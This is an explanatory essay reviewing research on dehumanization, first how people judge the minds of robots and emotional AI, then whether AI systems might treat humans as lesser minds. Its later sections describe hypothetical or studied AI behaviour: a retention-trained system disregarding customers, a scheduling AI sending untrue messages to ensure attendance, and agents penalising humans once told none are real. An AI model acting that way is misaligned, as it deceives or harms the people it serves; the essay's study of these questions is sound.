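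The researchers call this tendency anti-robot speciesism, by analogy with valuing animals less because of their species. They conclude that people "do not rationally attribute capabilities to perfectly humanlike robots". This goes further than the evidence allows, because participants may have accepted that the robot would behave exactly like a person but still doubted that it would feel anything. Someone can believe that consciousness requires a living body, and may be mistaken, without wanting to favour humans.

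To test whether favouritism matters, De Freitas and colleagues measured how far people agreed with statements like "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". Two days later, participants saw a picture of a shop employee and rated how comfortable they would feel with the employee and how likely they would be to visit the shop and recommend it. One group believed the employee was human, and another believed it was a perfectly humanlike robot. A third group rated the employee believing it was human, then learned it was a robot and answered again. The final sample was 610 people.

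| What participants believed | Average evaluation from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| The employee was human | 6.44 |
| The employee was a robot | 5.67 |
| The employee was human, then a robot | 5.53 |

People who had already rated the employee as a human rated the robot no higher than people who knew from the start that it was a robot. Among those who knew from the start, only participants with higher speciesism scores (about two-thirds of the sample) rated the robot significantly lower than the human.

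This looks like prejudice, but the questionnaire may partly measure the belief it is meant to explain, because people who believe that robots can't feel would also agree that robots count for less. Speciesism also made no difference among participants who learned the truth later, perhaps because they all disliked the deception. A customer can also prefer a human shop assistant without denying the robot a mind. In the experiment with the two videos, participants rated the threat to jobs higher than the threat to safety or to human distinctiveness, and people who worry about jobs have a reason to avoid a shop that uses robots.

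### Robots in radioactive mines

People who want to use an animal have a motive to believe that it can't suffer much. De Freitas and colleagues cite a study in which participants thought kangaroos less capable of suffering when the researchers labelled them as food animals. The label doesn't change what a kangaroo can feel, so something else must explain the difference. One explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own values. People who like animals but eat them can reduce this discomfort by doubting that the animals suffer.

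De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people do the same with robots. They told all participants that humans had built robots "indistinguishable from humans, both physically and mentally", and showed them a video in which one introduced itself. One group learned nothing more. Another read that the robots' parts slowly wear out until the robots die. A third read that people send the robots into places too dangerous for humans, such as radioactive mines, where radiation kills them early.

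The 519 participants who passed a comprehension check then rated whether the robot could understand when it was being harmed and contemplate its own existence. They also rated whether it would be wrong to harm the robot, exploit it or let it die.

| Average rating from 0 to 100 | Ability to comprehend harm | Moral concern |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 47.21 | 51.14 |
| Robots wear out and die | 48.58 | 49.49 |
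| Robots die from dangerous work | 40.05 | 35.32 |

Participants thought the robots in the mines understood harm less and deserved less concern. Merely mentioning death had no such effect. This is the best evidence in these experiments that convenience affects how much mind people see in a machine. It resembles the finding that people who saw less mind in sweatshop workers were more willing to endorse sweatshop labour. In the robot study, the researchers changed the robot's job, so we know the description caused the difference.

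It is less clear that participants were easing their consciences, since they didn't own the mine or send anyone into it and so had little to feel guilty about. They may instead have inferred from the job that the robot couldn't suffer, despite what they had read in the introduction. It is reasonable to suspect that engineers wouldn't give the ability to suffer to robots built to die in mines. Even participants who heard nothing about mines or death were sceptical of the introduction, rating the robot below 50 for comprehending harm.

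Perceived mind also explains only part of the loss of moral concern. Concern was about 16 points lower than in the group that learned nothing more, and the researchers estimate that about 4 of those points came from changes in beliefs about the robot's ability to comprehend harm. The other 12 must have another explanation. For example, participants may have thought that sending robots into the mines spares human miners, which can justify the practice even if the robots understand what is happening to them.

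### Emotional machines and the people beside them

Kim and McGill studied how people's views of machines affect their views of each other. They start from research on comparisons. In one study, people felt more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda, but less athletic after the same exercise with the basketball player Michael Jordan. Psychologists call the first effect assimilation, because people's judgments move towards the example, and the second contrast, because they move away from it. Moderate examples tend to produce assimilation, and extreme ones contrast.

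Kim and McGill reasoned that a machine with social and emotional skills might seem similar enough to people that it would become part of how we think about people in general. Because we still see less mind in the machine than in humans, this would make humans seem less human. They expected a machine that was obviously unlike us to have the opposite effect.

They first tested this with 195 people recruited through Prolific, the survey platform they also used for their other main experiments. Participants watched the two-legged robot Atlas either dance to music or do parkour, running and jumping over obstacles. Then they judged three proposals for employees: shakes instead of regular meals, tiny capsule bedrooms, and wristbands that track every movement. Participants who saw the robot dance attributed more mind to it than those who saw it do parkour. They also supported the proposals slightly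 more, with an average rating of 3.04 against 2.64 on a seven-point scale.

The groups didn't differ in their general attitudes to humans or their desire for power, so the dancing robot doesn't seem to have made people dislike humanity or feel threatened. But Kim and McGill didn't ask how human the employees seemed in this experiment. They found a similar result when they described an exercise mirror as encouraging its user rather than as measuring posture accurately.

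### A dancing robot with X-ray vision

In the second experiment, 451 people watched one of the same two videos and read about the robot's abilities. For half of them, the description added that the robot could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. All participants then rated people in general on eight statements, including that a person would be "mechanical and cold, like a robot". The table shows the average dehumanization scores. Higher scores mean participants saw people as less human.

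| Average from 1 to 7 | Dancing robot | Parkour robot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate abilities | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Superhuman vision | 2.83 | 3.16 |

The dancing robot led to more dehumanization than the parkour robot when its abilities were moderate, and to less when it had superhuman vision. In a separate test with 308 people, superhuman vision did not change how much mind they saw in the robot. Kim and McGill therefore think superhuman vision reversed the effect by putting the robot in a different category from humans.

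The more impressive robot produced less dehumanization, which also counts against the idea that impressive machines just make people look inferior. However, few people feel inadequate because they can't see X-rays, so a robot that was much better than people at comforting a friend might be a fairer test.

Comparing the three AI services tested which kind of ability matters. The 651 participants rated the service they had read about, then rated people in general on the same eight statements.

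| Average from 1 to 7 | Dehumanization of people | Mechanistic items only |
|---|---|---|
| EmpathicMind (emotional) | 3.12 | 3.13 |
| InsightMind (cognitive) | 2.92 | 2.84 |
| Mind Pre-check (plain) | 2.86 | 2.77 |

Only the emotional service significantly increased dehumanization. InsightMind had also seemed to have more agency than the plain service, but participants who read about it dehumanized people no more than those who read about the plain service. The difference was clearest for mechanistic dehumanization, and the animalistic items showed no significant differences. This fits the theory well, because the emotional service stood out most in experience, and participants then saw people as colder and more superficial rather than more like animals.

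The effect is small, about a quarter of a point between the emotional and plain services. Enock and colleagues' objection to other measures also applies here, because calling people superficial or cold insults them as well as denying their humanity. Attitudes to humans did not change in the first experiment, which partly answers this objection, but Kim and McGill did not report the same check for the three services.

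What people mean by "human" may also change as machines improve. Kim and McGill cite evidence that people put more weight on qualities that AI seems to lack, such as emotion. Xu et al. (2025) similarly proposed that people who see agency in robots treat agency as less important to being human. If so, a clever but reserved person could come to seem less human even if no one changed their view of how much that person thinks or feels.

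### Gift cards and donations

The last two main experiments used choices with real consequences. In the first, 280 people read an article that described either AI's ability to understand and respond to emotions or AI's limitations. They then placed AI and a random stranger on a scale from 0, an object with no intelligence, to 100, a "fully developed, mentally and emotionally mature human". Finally, they read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose whether to receive an Amazon or a Costco gift card if they won a prize draw.

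In the other experiment, 331 people read about a virtual customer service assistant that either adapted its tone to customers' emotional needs or summarized their details. Participants rated the assistant and a human operator on the same scale, and could donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer service staff.

| | Article: emotional AI | Article: limited AI | Assistant: emotional | Assistant: practical |
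|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanness of the AI | 40.89 | 26.63 | 38.64 | 28.14 |
| Humanness of a person | 77.76 | 83.43 | 83.73 | 88.31 |
| Chose the Amazon card | 65% | 52% | | |
| Donated the bonus | | | 37% | 50% |

In both experiments, participants who read about emotional AI rated the AI as more human and the person as less human. In the gift card study, this narrowed the gap between the two ratings by about 20 points, with about 14 coming from higher ratings of AI and 6 from lower ratings of people.

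The differences in behaviour are larger than we might expect from such small changes in the ratings of people. In Kim and McGill's mediation analysis, the effect that ran through the ratings of AI and then of people was statistically significant in both experiments, but it was 0.04 out of a total effect of 0.51 on the choice of gift card, and 0.03 out of 0.54 on donations. These figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that dehumanization accounts for less than a tenth of the difference in each experiment.

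The texts that participants read may have influenced the results in other ways. An enthusiastic article about technology might make people think better of a technology company such as Amazon. The article about AI's limitations also praised "intrinsic human empathy and intuition", so it may have raised participants' opinion of people, rather than the other article having lowered it. In the customer service study, only the description of the practical assistant mentioned that customers might go on to speak to a human operator, which may have made participants who read it more inclined to donate to the operators.

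A group that read nothing about AI would help show which description changed the ratings. The earlier comparison with a plain service comes close to including such a group and is the better evidence that emotional AI lowers people's view of humans.

In a supplementary experiment, people gave less to a humanitarian charity after seeing an AI agent with a humanlike appearance than after seeing one without. Humanlike features on an ordinary product had no such effect, so superficial human features don't seem to be enough to cause it. *Methodological Details Appendix*, which accompanies Kim and McGill's paper, also lists a repeat of the gift card study using the eight statements instead of the slider. Participants again chose the Amazon card more often after reading about emotional AI, and showed more mechanistic but not more animalistic dehumanization.

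Kim and McGill preregistered all their studies and found the effect with several kinds of machine, so chance is unlikely to explain all the results. But they ran all the experiments themselves, and participants usually judged people within minutes of learning about the machine. Kim told Dolan (2025), in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, that she wants to study how the effects develop over time and whether AI also changes how people see themselves. Someone who uses a friendly assistant for years might stop comparing it with people, or might compare them constantly.

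Research on animals gives some reason to doubt that such comparisons easily change how people see each other. Earlier studies suggested that narrowing the perceived divide between humans and animals reduces subtle dehumanization. *Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults* (2024) reports that describing animals as having humanlike minds did not reduce the blatant kind. This shows that making something else seem more human need not change how people rate humans. It is consistent with the findings of Kim and McGill, who studied machines and mostly used milder measures.

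LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) recommends that companies emphasize AI's nonhuman abilities and remind customers when they are dealing with a real person. The finding about the robot with X-ray vision supports the first suggestion. The second is plausible, but Kim and McGill themselves say it needs more research.

### People who take advice from AI

Using a machine can also affect how others see a person. In eight preregistered studies, Dang and Liu (2024), *Extended artificial intelligence aversion*, had 2,317 participants judge people who sought advice from either AI or another human. Participants attributed less humanness to those who consulted AI, especially less emotional capacity and fewer human nature traits. They also saw these people as less similar to themselves, which partly explained the result, particularly among participants more averse to AI.

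Participants who dehumanized AI users more were less willing to help them and supported them less on a behavioural measure. The effect was weaker when participants saw humanlike qualities in the AI, or when the person used generative AI, which produces text or images.

This last result seems to conflict with Kim and McGill's, where a more humanlike AI made people seem less human, and with the argument of Monti et al. (2026) that making machines seem human can reflect badly on their users. But Dang and Liu asked about someone who had chosen to consult AI. Participants may have assumed that this person resembled the AI, in which case a warmer AI would make its user seem warmer. Kim and McGill mostly asked about strangers or employees who had no such connection with the machine. The same friendly chatbot could therefore improve how people see its users and slightly worsen how they see everyone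 else.

Participants also learn something about a person from the choice of adviser. Suppose two people need a present for a friend's wedding, and one asks a wedding expert while the other asks an AI. We might think the second person colder because consulting a machine looks like a lack of effort. That judgment may be unfair, but it is about how much he cares for his friend, and we can make it without thinking he is any less human.

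## Whether an artificial mind could see humans as less than full minds

If people can misjudge the minds of machines, the reverse might also happen. One argument for expecting this has three premises: perceivers attribute less mind to those unlike them, an artificial mind would be unlike humans, and attributing less mind to someone lowers moral concern for them. If all three are true, an artificial mind would tend to see humans as lesser minds and care less about what happens to them.

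If an artificial system predicted, described and treated people as if they thought or felt less than they do, this would matter even if the system weren't conscious.

### Does unlikeness matter?

Unlikeness only partly explains why humans dehumanize each other. On the Ascent scale, Americans rated Japanese people about as highly as themselves but Arabs much lower, and it is hard to argue that Japanese people are that much more like Americans than Arabs are. Conflict, status and motive matter too. People saw less mind in a robot when they read that robots like it worked in radioactive mines, although this made the robot no less like them.

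An artificial mind could acquire something like a motive for seeing humans as less than full minds, even if it has no enemies, no status to defend and no guilt to ease. Suppose a company trains a system by rewarding it for persuading customers not to cancel their subscriptions. Versions that take a customer's reasons for leaving seriously will receive less reward, so training may favour versions that disregard those reasons.

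People also see minds in things unlike themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a survey in which most people in a representative American sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that we treat something as if it had a mind when it produces fluent, responsive language. A system that learned this rule from us would have good reason to apply it to humans, who produced nearly all the language it learned from.

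A language model has no body and can run as thousands of copies at once, but it learned its concepts from human writing, including those of fear, remorse and pain. That origin weakens the premise that an artificial mind would be unlike us.

### Prejudices learned from people

Human writing also contains human prejudices. In *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 56 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", 2,000 for each model. All but four models showed ingroup favouritism, completing "We are" more positively, and all but six showed outgroup hostility, completing "They are" more negatively.

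Later studies found more specific biases. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B models predicted more intense emotions when two people belonged to the same group, and less intense ones for minorities overall. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) compared how models and people rated groups such as bisexuals and nonbinary people on warmth and competence.

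These studies are about prejudice between human groups. The "we" in a sentence about immigrants is usually a nation, so a model that completes "They are" with an insult is repeating what some humans think of others. To have a low view of humans in general, a model would have to attribute less mind to people regardless of their group, which it could do even while treating every nation equally.

### Understanding people and caring about them

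Researchers disagree about whether even humans care less about those in whom they see less mind, and the reasons for thinking they do may not apply to machines. In Bandura's theory, dehumanizing a victim removes the distress that would normally keep a person from harming them. If a system that feels no distress treats people well, it must do so for some other reason, such as its developers having trained it not to harm them. That training might work just as well if the system attributed very little mind to anyone.

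Understanding people doesn't guarantee concern for them either. In one story that researchers use to test language models, Sarah puts a can of soup in her basket without knowing that it contains broken glass. To predict that she will pay for it, a model has to account for her not knowing about the glass. But it could use the same knowledge to warn her or to sell her the soup. Some cruelty even depends on recognizing a mind, as we saw with mobs who want their victims to understand why they are suffering. Something can also protect people without representing their minds, as a seat belt does.

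According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, language models match humans on static tests of reasoning about other minds. But they don't reliably use what they represent about people's beliefs when planning their actions, and often need an explicit prompt to do so.

### Three ways to misjudge a patient

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule operations and send messages to patients. One patient, Tom, dreads his operation and has asked to postpone it. Each form of dehumanization would lead the system to treat Tom in a different way, but each of these behaviors also has more ordinary explanations.

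| How the system sees Tom | What it might do | What else could explain this |
|---|---|---|
| Animalistic: a slow reasoner with little agency | Refuse to postpone without weighing his reasons | Patients do misjudge risks, or the hospital told it to avoid delays |
| Mechanistic: an input with a predictable output | Send whatever message makes him likeliest to turn up, true or not | The designers rewarded it only for attendance |
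| Omission: not as a mind at all | Move his operation three times without considering the effect on him | Nobody gave it any information about his feelings |

To detect the animalistic form, we could give the system the same reasons for a delay, once from a patient and once from another AI with an equally good record of judgment. The system should weigh them equally. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms when asked directly. But when the models had to choose one to make a prediction, they tended to choose the algorithm, even if the human had performed better. The models may underestimate human judgment, but smaller models made this mistake more often, so some may have failed to use the information about past performance.

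A system might also give humans less weight if its concern depended on intelligence. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), models were even more inclined than adults to save humans rather than dogs or pigs from a sinking boat. But when the choice was between a human and a chimpanzee with equal cognitive capacities, every model chose the midpoint of the scale. If these models' choices depend on cognitive capacity, a system that considered itself far more intelligent than humans might value them less. However, the midpoint answers could also reflect a tendency to avoid choosing.

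Mechanistic dehumanization is easy to confuse with ordinary prediction. An airline that overbooks flights treats passengers as statistics, but its staff know that passengers have feelings. A better test would compare how a system treats two patients who are equally certain to attend, only one of whom is terrified. A system that represents patients only as inputs would send both the same message, because the terror makes no difference to the output. This test works only if the hospital has given the system a goal beyond attendance.

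To detect omission, we could ask the system how Tom will feel about a third delay, then see whether it changes the schedule. If it predicts his distress correctly and then changes the schedule, it had the knowledge but hadn't used it, like the surgeon who thinks only about the gallbladder. Omission is particularly plausible in language models because the link between representing beliefs and planning actions is brittle. A simple scheduling program would also ignore Tom's dread, but it can't represent minds, so it isn't overlooking his in the same sense.

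### Human lives and android lives

Several studies have made models choose between humans and machines. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used dilemmas based on *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game about androids who may be conscious. In three short dilemmas, the model had to choose whether to sacrifice an android to save a human, to sacrifice one to preserve information that could save a human, and to shoot another android for information needed to keep humans safe. The researchers put each dilemma to 12 models 118 times. The table shows how often five of the models put the human interest first.

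| | Save a human | Preserve information | Shoot for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 97.5% | 83.9% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 94.1% | 61.0% | 0.8% |

When a human life was directly at stake, all 12 models chose the human at least 94% of the time. Yet seven usually refused to shoot the android. Li and colleagues interpret these refusals as abandoning the principle that humans come first. Claude Sonnet 3.7 objected to the idea that androids are "merely tools without value", but it also said that shooting one would compromise its integrity.

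The models may simply have been refusing to commit violence. To find out, we would need a version in which the victim is a human and the information would save other humans. If the models refused to shoot a human too, their refusal to shoot the android would not be evidence of how they value androids. The scoring of the full game has the same ambiguity. Raters counted shooting the android as protecting humans from harm, so a model that refused lost points for harmlessness.

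These models are also older, and their responses to short dilemmas may not reliably predict what they would do elsewhere. Three-quarters of the models behaved significantly differently when given a scene from the game with pictures and dialogue instead of a short written version.

### Exchange rates between lives

In an earlier study, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) reached a more alarming conclusion. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred. They then gave each outcome a utility, a number that represents how much the model values it. They chose the utilities that best predicted the model's answers. For each kind of outcome, they fitted a curve based on the logarithm of the quantity, so each additional life adds less utility than the one before.

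In an invented example, a model's choices fit a utility of ln N for saving N people from country A, and ln N + 0.7 for saving N people from country B. Saving one person from B has a utility of 0.7, because ln 1 is zero. To find how many people from A are worth as much, we solve:

ln N = 0.7, so N = e^0.7 ≈ 2

If a model values two lives from group A as much as one from group B, the exchange rate is two to one. Using such exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. It also valued the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans.

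The differences between countries concern human groups, so only the result about AI agents bears on humans in general. But "some humans" doesn't specify which humans, and that matters because someone can care more about a neighbour's dog than about a dictator without having a low opinion of humanity.

The method also forces models to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o and found that the model valued lives in different countries equally when the scale had a neutral midpoint, but ranked them when it didn't. When 24 models were allowed to answer that they had no preference or that it depended, they did so in 48% to 100% of cases, according to *Mind the Gap* (2026).

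The forced choices aren't random, however. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers calculated utilities for seven newer models and used them to predict choices left out of the calculation. The predictions were right 94% of the time on average. But consistent choices can come from weak preferences. A person who barely cares whether she drinks tea or coffee may still choose tea every time if she can't say "either". The same paper also reports a gap between these utilities and how models behave.

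### A preference for AI-written text

Models could also disadvantage humans without having any view of them. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed data that Laurito and colleagues had collected for *AI-AI Bias* (2024; final version 2025). A human and five models had each written a description of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same five models then chose between the human's description and a model's, seeing each pair in both orders.

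| Who wrote the product description | How often models chose it over the human's | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77–95% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55–76% | 29% |

Laurito and his co-authors warn that AI systems making economic decisions could discriminate against humans in general. For example, if an employer uses a model to sort job applications, applicants who write their own letters could lose to those who use a chatbot.

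The preference could come from loyalty to AI or from a taste for a certain style. Żatuchin tested whether models particularly favoured their own writing. After adjusting for how attractive each model's writing was and how much each model favoured AI text in general, he found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study would almost certainly have detected a five-point difference. He concludes that the models prefer the same kind of prose. He owns a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but his data are public. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

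A shared taste for AI text could still be loyalty to AI as a whole, so it also matters how models judge a text when they are told who wrote it. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and 13 models judged literary passages with correct labels, false labels or none. People chose AI-written passages 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct, but 61.5% of the time when the labels said that a human had written them. The models were also biased toward passages labelled as human-written, even when the researchers described the other author as "an award-winning AI". So models seem to prefer the style of AI text, but also text that they are told a human wrote. They may have learned the second preference from people who distrust AI writing, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if they looked down on humans.

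A preference for AI systems is different from enthusiasm for AI as a field. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found that changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised models' salary predictions by about 10%. A model could overestimate these salaries without having a low opinion of human minds.

### Agents who believe they are dealing with humans

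*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI systems treat humans as an outgroup. It adapts a classic experiment in which people divide rewards between members of two meaningless groups. Each of 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, repeatedly divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns. Column 7 split the points roughly equally, and lower-numbered columns favoured the agent's own group. In one version, column 1 gave 19 points to the ingroup member and took 14 from the outgroup member.

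The researchers varied how much the outgroup member lost for each point the ingroup member gained. In one condition, the outgroup also consisted of agents. In another, the researchers told the agents that the outgroup was entirely human.

| Average column chosen | Outgroup loses double | Loses the same | Loses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other group: agents | 4.67 | 4.17 | 2.84 |
| Other group: humans | 6.73 | 6.72 | 6.95 |
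| Humans, after tampering | 6.02 | 2.88 | 2.22 |

When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents chose columns close to 7. They clearly favoured their own group over other agents, but the bias disappeared when the others were human, which is the opposite of what the argument from unlikeness predicts.

The last row shows that the bias returned when the researchers altered the agents' instructions and memories to convince them that no real humans were taking part. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents treat humans as an outgroup when they are uncertain whether someone is human. But they never tested ordinary uncertainty, because they told the agents that the study was "fully simulated" and that any mention of humans was only part of the scenario. An agent that accepts this has no reason to think that taking away points will hurt anyone.

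The group boundary is also less clear than the title suggests. The researchers told each agent that it was a middle-school student, and one agent explained its choice as a way to support its "classmate", so it is hard to tell whether a language model playing a schoolchild sees humans as a different kind of being. The experiment does show a practical risk, since an agent that treats people fairly only when it identifies them as human may treat them badly if it mistakes them for bots.

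### Asking a model about human minds

No published study seems to have asked a language model to rate humans in general on the Ascent scale or on a measure of infrahumanization. In the closest study, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), Kim, Street and colleagues asked three small models to answer questions such as "To what extent does the average robot have consciousness?" on a scale from 0 to 10. The questions covered technology, animals, nature, chatbots and humans, and each was repeated 100 times.

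To test how safety training affects the answers, the researchers compared a model's internal activity when it read harmful and harmless requests, and used the difference to find a pattern associated with refusing. When they removed this pattern, the models carried out most harmful requests and attributed more mind to almost everything. Ratings rose by 2.28 points for chatbots, 2.13 for technology, 2.32 for nature and 1.62 for animals, but by only 0.74 for humans, a borderline significant change. The models' ability to work out what characters in stories believed did not change significantly.

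Safety training seems to make models less likely to attribute minds to nonhuman things, but has little effect on how they rate humans. This may be partly because the models already gave humans high ratings, which left less room for an increase. The study can't show whether models attribute less mind to humans than people do, because the 500 Americans it compared them with answered only the questions about nonhuman things.

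Kim and colleagues also suggest that models have an "AI-centric bias", because they attribute more mind to technology and less to animals than people do. Their results support this only for models without the refusal pattern, since models with it rated everything in the comparison, including technology, lower than people did.

If someone gave a model the Ascent scale, the result would be hard to interpret. The scale's picture ends with a modern human at 100, so a model that placed humans there might just be describing the picture. The scale also has no position above modern humans for a system that considered itself superior.

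The infrahumanization score has a different problem, because it assumes that the perceiver's own group has emotions. Suppose a model says that AI systems feel nothing, so it rates them 0 for both primary and secondary emotions. It rates humans 80 for primary emotions and 70 for secondary ones. Its score is:

(0 − 0) − (70 − 80) = 10

The positive score would count as infrahumanization, although this model has attributed far more remorse and hope to humans than to itself.

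Training can also make the answers flattering. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models playing survey respondents gave more benevolent answers than real people. When the researchers gave three of the models antisocial personas, the answers moved towards the human average but never past it. A model's high rating of humans may therefore reflect how its developers trained it to answer. A low rating wouldn't establish contempt either, because the model may feel nothing and so be unable to despise anyone, or it may be repeating a cynical remark about humanity that it learned from humans.

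Ratings could still be useful if they predicted how models behave, as people's Ascent ratings predict their support for violence. To test this, researchers would need many different models, because asking one model the same question a hundred times is more like interviewing one person repeatedly than surveying a hundred people. They could then check whether the models that attribute less feeling to humans also send the terrified patient the same message as the calm one.
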